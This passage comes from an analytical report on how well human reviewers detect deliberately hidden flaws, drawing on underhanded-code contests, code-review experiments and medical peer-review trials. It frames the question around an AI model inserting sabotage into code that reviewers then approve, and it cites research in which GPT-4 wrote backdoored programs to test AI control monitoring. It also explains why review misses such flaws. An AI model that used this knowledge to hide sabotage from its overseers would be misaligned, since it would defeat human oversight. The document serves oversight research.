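For the 2015 round, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. They imagined two countries that have agreed to destroy warheads, each wanting proof that the other is not handing over fakes. An inspector could scan a warhead for fissile material such as plutonium, but the scan would also reveal design secrets. The countries put a computer program between the scanner and the inspector that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no".

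The inspector loses her easiest check, which is to look at the scan and see whether the answer is right, because the program exists to keep the scan from her. She has to trust the code, which the country under inspection may have written or helped to write. The problem is old. In the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, Craver recalls that in the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons found a potential weakness in a system that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed together for the SALT II arms treaty.

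Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write a comparison that generally worked properly but accepted a fake under special conditions that the host country could create. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries. About a third used the same trick, which he thinks every programmer should know about. Most of those missed the shortlist, some because they left out a precaution that a C programmer would notice was missing.

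Linus Åkesson won the contest with a program of about 60 lines. Designing its flaw took close knowledge of how C handles numbers and some knowledge of what the scanner's readings look like. Craver thought a reader who missed the one crucial confusion would find nothing else odd in the program. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said such code could let states take credit for disarmament without disarming. The organization's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that there were no standards for writing or reviewing software of this kind.

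Inspectors who know warheads rather than C would be generalist reviewers here, much as in the encryption example. Craver delayed the results by about two weeks so that the Nuclear Threat Initiative could consider the entries as real inspectors would. But the feedback he published is about whether the attacks were realistic. For example, the inspection experts could not rule out that a host country might tamper with the computer. He does not report whether any inspector tried to find the flaws, or how many they found.

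### Wheeler's study of 40 programs

David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, wanted to know whether simple precautions could stop this kind of code. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), he examined 40 entries to the Obfuscated V Contest, two of them his own. He had also asked for the full set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it.

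For each program, Wheeler identified the lines that did the damage. Five familiar kinds of problem accounted for 25 of the 40. He then picked five countermeasures, partly on the basis of what he had found:

- a tool that watches for memory errors while the program runs
- strict limits on one error-prone feature of C
- a ban on names containing letters that look like digits
- editors and formatting rules that separate comments from working code
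- the warnings of a standard compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run

At least one of these caught 30 of the 40 programs. None of them requires the reviewer to be cleverer than the author, or even to suspect anything.

Wheeler also judged whether each program would look suspicious to an experienced developer. Adding up his ratings gives this picture:

| | Suspicious to a reader | Not suspicious |
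|---|---|---|
| Caught by a countermeasure | 9 | 21 |
| Not caught | 6 | 4 |

He counts three programs in the last cell instead of four, since one got through only because of a defect in the compiler's warnings, which he reported to its developer. By either count, the countermeasures caught most of the programs that might have got past a reader.

The judges' scores were a poor guide to which programs were hard to catch. The countermeasures caught all four highest-scoring entries, while the three that Wheeler considered both unsuspicious and able to evade the countermeasures scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 out of 10. This is because the judges scored creativity as well as believability, and a dull mistake can be harder to catch than an ingenious one.

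Wheeler chose the precautions after seeing the entries, as he says himself, so the figure of 30 out of 40 is not an estimate of how well they would do elsewhere. He aimed only to show that a few general measures can often work. Instead of running the memory tool on every program, he judged what it would find. His compiler was also much newer than the ones Horn's entrants had to use, so they had no chance to design around its warnings. A saboteur inside a company might know exactly which tools his colleagues run, so Wheeler suggests keeping the details of some countermeasures secret.

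The winners of the Underhanded C Contest were probably harder to detect. Craver says that compiler warnings at the time did not expose any of the winning or runner-up programs of 2007. Defenders can learn from contests too. After a 2017 contest for Solidity, a language for writing contracts that run on a blockchain, Solidity's developers changed the language and its compiler to expose some of the tricks. Heintel (2020), in *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*, lists uncovering flaws in the language's design among the aims of the next round.

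### Flaws that are hard to find even with a hint

Horn's contest had published a one-line explanation of each entry. Wheeler found that four of these were wrong or misleading, or did not match any attack in the published code. He concluded that a flaw can be hard to find even for someone who knows the code is malicious and has a hint about why.

The four cases are not equally good evidence for this. In one, the explanation pointed to an oddity that was not the main cause of the miscount, which is the kind of error Wheeler has in mind. In another, the program was sound, and an unrecorded instruction to the compiler caused the damage. A third program seemed to count votes correctly, so Wheeler left it out of his 40. The fourth explanation was probably just badly worded. Still, Craver also found it hard to work out what the more than 100 entries from 2008 did.

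Wheeler found the flaws easier to spot as he went on. This may be entirely because he had sorted the programs roughly from hardest to easiest, but he suspects that practice helped and that reviewers could train on such examples. Adam Caudill, who helped found a similar contest for cryptography, wrote in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest* (2015) that he, too, wanted the entries to become training material for reviewers.

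Experience can also make a reviewer easier to fool. Wheeler describes a Python program that would fool only a reader who also knew another programming language. Most professionals know several, so they would be more likely to miss the flaw than someone who had learned only Python. Wheeler himself missed the warning signs when he opened the program in an editor that coloured the code. Four experienced reviewers could all miss the flaw for the same reason.

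### When the flaw is in the cryptography

Caudill and Taylor Hornby started the Underhanded Crypto Contest in 2014. Their invitation, reproduced in *Underhanded Crypto* (ianG, 2014), asked for encryption systems that look "secure to experts" but contain a hidden weakness. Entrants could also weaken an existing program. The contest ran until 2018.

Wheeler found that many of the contest's winners, unlike the programs he had studied, relied on highly technical weaknesses in cryptography rather than on easily missed features of a programming language. He concluded that specialists must carry out in-depth reviews in such specialised fields. This is the most direct support from contests for the claim that narrow expertise can deceive generalist reviewers.

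Hornby's *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest* describes five submissions to a small 2015 contest with two categories, one for altering the encryption program GnuPG and one for a system that checks passwords. To recognise either winning flaw as serious, a reviewer had to know what kind of randomness the system needed and what an attacker could do if that randomness was missing. A good programmer without this knowledge might understand every line of the code and still not realise that the flaw mattered.

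In the detection model, most Underhanded C entries lower d, the chance that a reviewer who knows enough notices the flaw. Their readers know enough C to understand the flaw once somebody points it out, and a compiler can catch some of what they overlook. A flaw that requires knowledge of cryptography to recognise can bring p, the chance that the reviewer knows enough, close to zero, and attention cannot make up for that. Wheeler's tools would still help indirectly because, as he notes, reviewers who no longer have to look for language tricks can spend their time understanding what the software does.

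But Wheeler did not examine the cryptographic entries in detail, and the contrast is less sharp than his summary suggests. *The Underhanded Crypto Contest*, a set of slides by Caudill, Hornby and Arcieri, shows that the 2014 contest had 16 entries and that the winning entry used an ordinary programming mistake, while the runner-up, by Gaëtan Leurent, had a flaw in a cryptographic protocol. The 2014 winner was John Meacham, apparently the same programmer who won the Underhanded C Contest in 2008.

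Craver's 2007 contest supports the same conclusion. Entrants had to write an encryption program that decrypted every file correctly but occasionally produced an encrypted file that an adversary could crack. This program is almost identical to the module in the encryption example, yet the winning flaw was a programming mistake that a generalist reviewer with a good knowledge of C could have understood. So finding the flaw in encryption software does not always require a cryptographer. A cryptographer is needed when the flaw itself is cryptographic, but the company cannot know in advance whether it is.

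The contest also does not show how much a cryptographer would help. The organisers asked for designs that would look secure to experts, and their judges were specialists. Nobody gave the same entries to ordinary programmers and to cryptographers to see which group found more flaws. Wheeler's advice is sensible, since a reviewer without the relevant knowledge has little chance of finding such flaws, but a specialist might also have missed some of them without being told to expect one.

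### Contests as evidence about reviewers

The contests show that a person can write a short, clear program that does specific harm and looks like an honest mistake. That is a problem for the generality view, at least where reviewers only read the code. The entrants did not need general superiority, and many did not need local superiority either, because they used features of C that their readers could have known equally well. Their advantage was that they chose where to put the flaw and had time to polish everything around it.

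Craver set the task, but the entrants decided nearly everything else. In 2015, for example, they could use any justifiable formula for comparing scans and choose what would trigger the false match. Real authors often have less freedom. A programmer who has to fit a change into a large existing system cannot arrange the whole program around the flaw he wants to hide. The GnuPG category was closer to ordinary work, though it drew only three entries. But an AI model asked to write a complete encryption module for a company would have about as much freedom as Craver's entrants.

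The judges chose the best of the entries they received, so the famous ones are weak evidence of how often an attempt succeeds. If 100 people entered and three wrote something brilliant, the contest would have its winners even if an ordinary reviewer would have caught the other 97. The judges also considered more than how likely a program was to get past a reviewer. Craver told Pipe Dream that humour sometimes counted and that the result depended on what impressed the judges most.

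Contest entrants never have to answer questions, the part of a review that defenders of the generality view care about most. They also risk less if they fail. An entrant who hides a flaw clumsily loses a small prize, whereas an employee could lose his job, and a company might withdraw an AI model.

None of these contests measured a detection rate. The judges knew that they were looking for malice, which should have made them more alert than colleagues reviewing routine work. In 2015, Craver had entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help. He could then have counted the flaws they found unaided, but he published no such figure. He concluded that the contest illustrates a need for more code review, but measuring how much more would take a different kind of test. *Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes a course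 at Rice University that came closer to such a test, in which student teams planted flaws in voting software and then searched their classmates' code for them.

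## Experiments with planted flaws in code

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the flaws are, giving the same code to several reviewers, and counting which flaws each one finds. Researchers have run a handful of such experiments since 2004. Most of the flaws were of common kinds that took no rare expertise to plant, so the experiments give a baseline for how much reviewers miss when the code's author knows little more than they do.

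### Thirty hired reviewers

In 2013, Anne Edmundson, Matthew Finifter, David Wagner and three colleagues reported on 30 developers they had hired to review a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to do harm. They were of three types, all long familiar to web developers. One type, SQL injection, lets an attacker run commands in the site's database. The other two exploit the trust between a website and its visitors' browsers.

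None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws, although they knew they were doing a security review. More experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Finifter's dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, adds that the reviewers were not very effective overall, that their performance varied widely, and that it did not correlate with education either.

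With only 30 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a small benefit from experience. Still, a company would have learned little from these reviewers' CVs about which of them to hire. Years of work are also a poor measure of the relevant knowledge, because someone can build websites for a decade without ever having to deal with one of these attacks.

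The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so good reviewers may find more flaws partly because they are more willing to object. A detection rate doesn't capture how false reports can discredit real ones. If six of a reviewer's ten objections are mistaken, a dishonest author can plausibly dismiss the other four as well, and a manager who can't judge them may believe the author.

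### A warning between two readings

A reviewer can miss a flaw because she would not recognise it or because she is not looking for it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' holidays. The researchers said they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

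Eighty participants received a version that allowed SQL injection. The other 66 received a version in which an employee could buy a negative number of extra holidays, so that the company would pay him. Both flaws occur because the program fails to check what a user enters, and participants could find either one from the code they were given.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Participants who had not found it could then look again.

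| Flaw | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

In the first review, the detection rate for SQL injection was about three times as high. (The researchers call it seven times more likely to be found, but that figure compares odds, which exaggerate the difference when rates are this high.)

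More participants missed the flaw that takes less specialised knowledge to understand. A reviewer needs some security training to recognise SQL injection, whereas anyone can see that buying minus five days of holiday makes no sense. But SQL injection has a standard textbook form, and several participants said they had spotted it because it was so common. To find the other flaw, a reviewer has to consider what a dishonest employee might type, and two-thirds never did, even after a warning.

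The researchers had also put an ordinary bug into the code, partly to check that participants were making an effort. About half found it, but the researchers did not detect that these participants were any more likely to find the vulnerability, so general diligence does not seem to be enough. How often participants reviewed code and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own did predict success in the first review. Finding the bug may have misled some people, since eight of those who never found the negative number said they had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability.

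The gain after the warning is harder to interpret. Nobody reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 people who succeeded the second time might have succeeded without one. They had also answered questions about security in between. All the participants were volunteers rewarded with a $5 donation to charity, so they had less reason to persist than someone whose own product was at stake.

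### Asking for a security review

The next experiment avoided the problem of the second reading by dividing participants into groups at random. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. Every version contained the same two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program copied private information into a log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that cryptographers have long considered unsafe.

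One group received no special instructions. The researchers asked the other three to look for security problems and also gave two of those groups a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, including one for each flaw. The other had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
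| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Simply asking for a security review made a large difference, and neither checklist added anything significant. The short checklist's result is surprising, because it came close to telling people where to look. Some participants admitted to ignoring the checklist or reading it only after they had finished the review.

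These rates can replace the invented ones in the encryption example. If four reviewers receive no instructions and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss the weak algorithm is (26/33)⁴, or about 39%. Asking them to look for security problems lowers this to about 2%. For the log flaw, the same request lowers the chance from 88% to 8%. Real colleagues overlook many of the same things, so the true improvement would be smaller, but asking takes almost no effort.

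Everyday review is probably closer to the first row of the table. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. Only nine mentioned security when first asked what kinds of problem they look for, but when later asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. At least one of these answers must be misleading, and the first is more believable because the questions had not yet brought up security.

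Most respondents (126) worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security. But developers may assume that someone else is doing it. One participant in the 2022 experiment, who did not know much about cryptography, missed the weak algorithm and said they would have expected a separate security assessment. If all four programmers in the encryption example think this way, and the company has arranged no such assessment, they share a blind spot regardless of their ability to find the flaw.

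### How much is ignorance and how much is inattention

In the detection model, a request to look for security problems should raise d, the chance that a reviewer notices a flaw they could recognise. It should hardly affect p, the chance that they could recognise the flaw at all, because reviewers won't learn from the request that MD5 is unsafe.

The groups were assigned at random, so about as many people should have known enough in each. When asked to look, 61% found the weak algorithm, so presumably at least 61% of the uninstructed group knew enough to find it too. Only 21% of them did. A rough upper estimate of their d is therefore 0.21/0.61, or about 35%. The same calculation gives an upper estimate of 7% for the log flaw. So developers who could have recognised these flaws usually missed them if nobody had mentioned security.

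The estimates are rough because the groups were small and reviewers looking for problems can also look things up. One participant with a checklist searched the web to find out how strong MD5 was, which raised that participant's p during the review. The model does not allow for a change in p. The exception is encouraging, because a reviewer who suspects she lacks some piece of common knowledge can easily find it.

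Asking for a security review removed about half of the misses. Participants explained the remaining misses differently depending on the flaw. Among those who had instructions but no checklist, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience for missing the weak algorithm. For the log flaw, six said they had overlooked it and four said they had lacked the knowledge. This pattern makes sense, because a programmer can understand a leaky log once somebody points to it, but can't tell from an algorithm's name that it is broken without already knowing. Still, people are not always right about why they failed, especially once they have seen the answer.

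One participant with a checklist had thought about MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice. As in the encryption example, the reviewer considered the right question and still approved the flaw, so telling this person to pay more attention would not have helped.

Specialist reviewers did better, but the evidence is very thin. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers, with five and two years' experience, reviewed the code without being told what the flaws were, and each found both flaws. But the researchers consulted them partly to make sure that the flaws were recognisable, and might have changed any flaw that the engineers missed. Votipka, in a University of Maryland dissertation, suggests that specialists' advantage comes from the variety of their security experience. Experts and non-experts searched for vulnerabilities by the same process, but the experts had more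 varied experience to guide them. This may also be why the checklists achieved so little, since they gave reviewers a procedure when they already had one.

### Students who audited one another

Nobody had tried hard to disguise the flaws in the two experiments by Braz and her colleagues. In the Hack-a-Vote exercise at Rice University, the students who planted the flaws wanted them to go undetected. About a dozen students in a graduate computer security course worked in pairs, and each pair spent two weeks altering a small electronic voting program as if somebody had bribed them to rig an election. Some of the alterations changed the vote totals, while others let people vote more than once, exposed how individuals had voted, or disabled the machines.

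Each pair then had a week to audit two other pairs' programs. They could not compare a program with the original, which would have revealed every change at once, but they had worked on the original and remembered it well. It was only about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented code. The students also knew that every program they received contained sabotage.

Two pairs of auditors examined each program. About two-thirds of the flaws were found by both pairs, and all but one were found by at least one pair. All four auditors missed the remaining flaw, which could disable a voting terminal.

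A few auditors also found a flaw without working out what it did. One such flaw could remove a candidate from the final count, though a mistake by its authors may have made it harder to interpret. A reviewer might report the odd code as a minor error, which would let whoever planted it claim it was an accident.

The exercise was small, and participants did it as coursework alongside other classes, but it is useful because the two sides were evenly matched. The authors and auditors were taking the same course, yet four auditors with graduate training in security still missed a planted flaw. Any advantage the authors had came from choosing the flaw and having two weeks to place it, not from knowing more about security.

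Real voting software is much larger. The code for one Diebold voting machine ran to more than 50,000 lines. An employee of the firm that independently reviewed it thought that something malicious would be easy to hide there and would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected. That was a personal estimate, but the detection rate would plausibly fall steeply as programs grow. Developers in the experiments by Braz and her colleagues missed most of the less familiar flaws in about 150 lines.

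### A program written to be checked

Ka-Ping Yee, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, designed Pvote, a voting program of only about 460 lines, for outsiders to verify. In 2007 he invited security experts to review it. For part of the review, he and Wagner gave them an altered version to see whether they could detect tampering by an insider.

Wagner described the arrangements in a message that appears in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The experts knew that a marked region of about 100 lines contained at least one planted flaw. They had a description of the program's design and a detailed written argument for why the original was secure, and they could ask its authors questions. The program was meant to be as clear as possible and the flaw was added as an afterthought, whereas a contest entry is built around its flaw.

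The authors told the experts to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully any factual question the experts could have checked themselves, such as how the programming language behaves or what the code does when it runs. They could mislead the experts about everything else, including why they had written something in a particular way.

This is the only one of these experiments in which reviewers could question a possibly dishonest author. According to the generality view, a narrow expert should give himself away under such questioning. Because of the promise, however, Yee and Wagner avoided a risk that a real saboteur faces. A saboteur may have to lie about checkable facts or refuse to answer, and either could raise suspicion. On the other hand, the reviewers already distrusted Yee and Wagner, whereas colleagues usually believe each other's explanations.

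Wagner says they chose a flaw that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast a few ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. So the experts had to find it by reading the code.

In the message, Wagner invited readers to look for the same flaw but did not report how the experts did. The message is still a useful standard of comparison because it describes a review under favourable conditions. The four programmers in the encryption example would have to read the whole module without knowing that anything was wrong or having any reason to doubt its author. Under Pvote's conditions, they would read about a fifth as much code, and they would read it with suspicion.

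Yee also had a kind of advantage in the review that the definition of local superiority tends to obscure. The experts presumably knew at least as much about security as he did, but he knew more about Pvote because he had written it. Nearly every author has this advantage at the start of a review. Yee tried to remove it by keeping the program short and documenting it thoroughly, and a company can require an AI model to do the same. The company would then need to check the documentation against the code, since the model would have written both.

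### What a missed flaw says about its author

The experiments suggest that reviewers' approval of bad work is usually weak evidence that the author knew something they didn't. Goldman's ratio gives a rough idea of how weak. Suppose a reviewer always misses a flaw that is beyond her knowledge. In the first review of the 2021 experiment, 79% of developers missed the negative number of holidays, which they all knew enough to catch. A miss is therefore only 1/0.79, or about 1.3, times as likely if the flaw needs expertise she lacks as if it doesn't. Even if four reviewers miss it independently, the ratio is only about 2.6.

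A miss is more informative when the reviewer has searched carefully. Reviewers who were looking for security problems missed the weak algorithm 39% of the time, which by the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 2.6 for a single person, still far from proof. Specialist reviewers would presumably miss fewer flaws of this sort, but four of the Hack-a-Vote auditors missed the same flaw despite specialist training and a warning. A specialist's failure to find a flaw also does not show that its author knew more than she did.

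Like the programming contests, these experiments show that an author can get a flaw past competent reviewers without having more expertise than they do, either in general or in the relevant specialty. It is harder to determine how much greater expertise in the specialty helps. That would require an experiment that gave generalist and specialist reviewers the same code, told them all to look for sabotage, and included both flaws that any programmer could recognise and flaws that only a specialist could. None of these studies met all of those conditions.

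The same comparison would be useful when the author is an AI model. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write subtly backdoored programs to test ways of catching them with a weaker, more trusted model and a limited amount of high-quality checking. If a company's staff approve a sabotaged module from such a model, the company should find out how many ordinary flaws they miss in code of the same length. If they miss many, asking for a security review is a cheaper first step than hiring a cryptographer, and Wheeler's automatic countermeasures would be cheaper still for the kinds of mistake they catch. If the staff find nearly all the ordinary flaws but still miss the model's, the company has a much better reason to think that the model used expertise that the staff lack.

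## Experiments with planted errors in scientific papers

Medical journals began planting errors in papers in the 1990s. In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to other researchers before deciding whether to publish it. This gives editors a large pool of reviewers, so some of these trials had several hundred participants. The reviewers were also closer to being specialists than the four programmers in the encryption example, since editors usually pick people who know the subject. But a reviewer cannot run a paper like a program and has only the authors' account of what they did.

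### Two weaknesses out of eight

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. With the authors' permission, they added eight weaknesses in its methods, analysis and interpretation, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. The final results, published in 1998, show that 16% found none.

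The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote a paper or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. One group thought it was doing an ordinary review and did about as well as those who knew they were in a study. Knowing that you are being studied is a much weaker prompt than being asked to look for security problems, which helped the programmers so much.

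On average, reviewers found slightly fewer than two of the eight weaknesses, or about 24%. Many journals use two reviewers. If their errors were independent, both would miss a given weakness with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, and between four and five of the eight would get through. The real number is probably higher, since reviewers tend to miss the same things.

William Baxt and colleagues at another journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, wrote an entire paper for their test, describing an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to 262 reviewers, and 203 returned a review. They reported in 1998 that the reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors and that 68% did not realise the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

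The 15 reviewers who recommended accepting Baxt's paper had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for the 117 who recommended rejecting it. This is expected, since reviewers object to the errors they notice, but it means that an editor who simply counts votes gives the reviewers who found the fewest errors as much weight as the others.

### Which errors reviewers catch

In the largest of these trials, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

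In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error. A clinical trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups are alike at the start. If doctors can steer healthier patients towards one treatment, that treatment will look better than it is. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

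Like SQL injection in the code experiments, biased randomization is a textbook error, so a reviewer can recognise it without thinking hard about the particular study. An error of context has no standard form, and catching it may take knowledge of the specific topic or only a reader who asks why anyone did the study.

The choice of papers suggests that ignorance of the topic was not the main problem. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same trial, that they chose studies of medical records and communication because these apply to every area of health care, and they wanted to avoid giving reviewers papers outside their expertise. That was sensible for testing peer review, but it removed the difference in knowledge that matters most for the question of narrow expertise. As in the code experiments, reviewers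 missed most of the errors even though the authors knew little or no more about the topic than they did.

### Errors that take only arithmetic to find

Some errors take hardly any specialised knowledge to spot. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 people a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained at least 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true, and the researchers had planted none of them. For example, it gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. It also recorded a change of −29.3 for a measurement that fell from 1,546 to 1,539, when the correct change was −7.

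The researchers told participants to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. Even so, participants missed 95.3% of them, and 62% found none. Half the participants were medical students, but the median number found by everyone else was also zero. People who had published more papers did slightly better, as did those who spent longer on the task. One person found 26 of the 39 discrepancies, so reading the report closely could reveal most of the errors.

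The instruction had less effect than its wording suggests. When the researchers asked participants afterwards what they had done, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions, which is how doctors normally read a trial. Those who recorded their time typically spent 20 minutes. The programmers who looked for security problems did much better, perhaps because they already had some practice in recognising such problems.

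None of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart failure that cannot go below zero. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to find and the readers' errors had been independent, the chance of all 260 missing a given one would have been 0.953^260, or about four in a million. So this discrepancy must have been much harder for these readers to find than the average one, though any of them could have understood the problem once somebody did the calculation.

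Peer reviewers found a problem in Cole's own study. The researchers had counted missing marks of statistical significance as discrepancies, which did not fit their own definition, and they dropped most of these from the analysis. So ordinary reviewers do catch real mistakes, including some made by researchers who study them.

### A day of training

If reviewers mainly lack knowledge, teaching them should help. Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of BMJ reviewers a day of training in how to assess clinical trials. They sent a second group a package of exercises based on the same material and gave a third group no training. The table gives the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found.

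| | No training | Training day | Exercises at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the exercises raised the detection rate from about 24% to 35%. By the third paper, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer did at the start. Training also made reviewers stricter. On the second paper, 92% of those who had done the exercises recommended rejection, compared with 76% of those without training. The researchers thought the paper should be rejected, so this was an improvement, but the trial included no sound papers, so it couldn't test whether trained reviewers would reject more of those too.

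Other evidence also suggests that brief training helps little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers, some of whom received mentoring or feedback from editors, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though individual results varied widely. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

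A company therefore cannot expect to turn its programmers into adequate reviewers of cryptography with a one-day course. Longer education may help. In a study of 286 pairs of reviews, summarised in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Susan van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Neither academic rank nor the number of papers someone reviewed each year made a detectable difference. But reviewers chose whether to get this training, so those who did may already have been more careful readers.

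### Adding a statistician

A heart specialist who reviews a trial of a heart drug is a specialist in the medicine but often a generalist in the statistics. Journals have tended to accept this. In a survey of clinical journals that also appears in the 1997 abstracts, editors said that knowledge of the subject mattered more in choosing reviewers than knowledge of research methods. Only 42% of their review forms covered statistical issues.

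Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested the effect of adding a statistical specialist to a journal's usual reviewers. The Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* normally sent each paper to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned papers to one of four arrangements: the usual two reviewers alone, or those two with a statistical reviewer, a letter suggesting a checklist, or both. Two evaluators who did not know the assignments scored each paper before and after revision on a scale from 36 to 180.

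The main analysis covered 115 papers. Papers improved by an average of 4.5 points without a statistical reviewer and 9.1 points with one. In the groups that also had the checklist, the averages were 4.7 and 11.3 points. The researchers estimated the statistician's effect at 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 6.7, and the checklist's at 0.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. For comparison, papers that the journal later rejected had started 15 points below those it accepted.

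The checklist's weak result is consistent with the experiments on code, though Cobo and colleagues only suggested using the checklist and did not ask whether anyone had. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions a later trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have produced small improvements.

The effect of adding a statistician is hard to interpret because papers in the statistician groups had three reviewers instead of two. No group received a third clinical reviewer, so part of the gain may have come from having an extra reader. The improvement was largest for the item on quantitative methods, which suggests that the specialism mattered. But organisation and style also improved significantly, and a good doctor could have helped with those. "Statistician" is also a loose description, since 18 of the 39 statistical reviewers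 had degrees in medicine, biology or psychology.

The trial measured the quality of revised papers, not how many errors reviewers found, which is a more serious problem for the question of sabotage. A specialist who exposes a fatal flaw may get a paper rejected without improving it, and a paper's score can rise because its author explains a bad analysis more clearly. Scores improved on an item covering signs of misconduct, including suspicion of forgery, but an author who had invented his data might gain points on that item by following the statistician's advice. The higher score is therefore not evidence that statisticians catch forgers.

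The trial supports the conditional view's advice to bring in a specialist, since someone with different training helped improve the reporting beyond what reviewers who knew the subject had achieved. But this measurable gain falls far short of showing that a specialist always has the knowledge to recognise the flaw, as the detection model assumes.

### Reviewers near the topic and far from it

Research funders face a related problem. They must judge proposals before anyone has done the work, and they often have to choose between reviewers who know the topic well and reviewers with no stake in it.

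Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this choice in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. Boudreau and colleagues then measured how closely each proposal overlapped with the evaluator's own expertise.

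Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own fields, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of distances. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of everything in a proposal, but especially more problems. Any scientist can see a proposal's promise fairly easily, but seeing why the method might fail takes detailed knowledge. If distant evaluators had merely been less certain, their scores would have been more scattered but no higher on average. The researchers also considered whether evaluators were marking down their competitors, but the overall pattern did not fit that explanation.

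This is the best evidence from scientific review for the sufficiency view's basic idea, that a generalist treats as sound whatever she cannot fault. Evaluators were more lenient with work outside their own field, but they gave lower scores to the proposals that departed furthest from established research and so were new to everyone. An author therefore cannot count on unfamiliarity to win approval.

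However, Boudreau and colleagues had no independent measure of which proposals were good and had not planted errors, so some of the problems the specialists noticed may have been trivial or imaginary. Their further analysis suggested that the closest experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, particularly for the best proposals. That agrees with the detection model, in which one specialist was worth several generalists, but it is a judgement about rankings, not a detection rate.

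Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the committees of scientists that score grant applications at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. She found that committee members were better informed about projects in their own area, but also more biased. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

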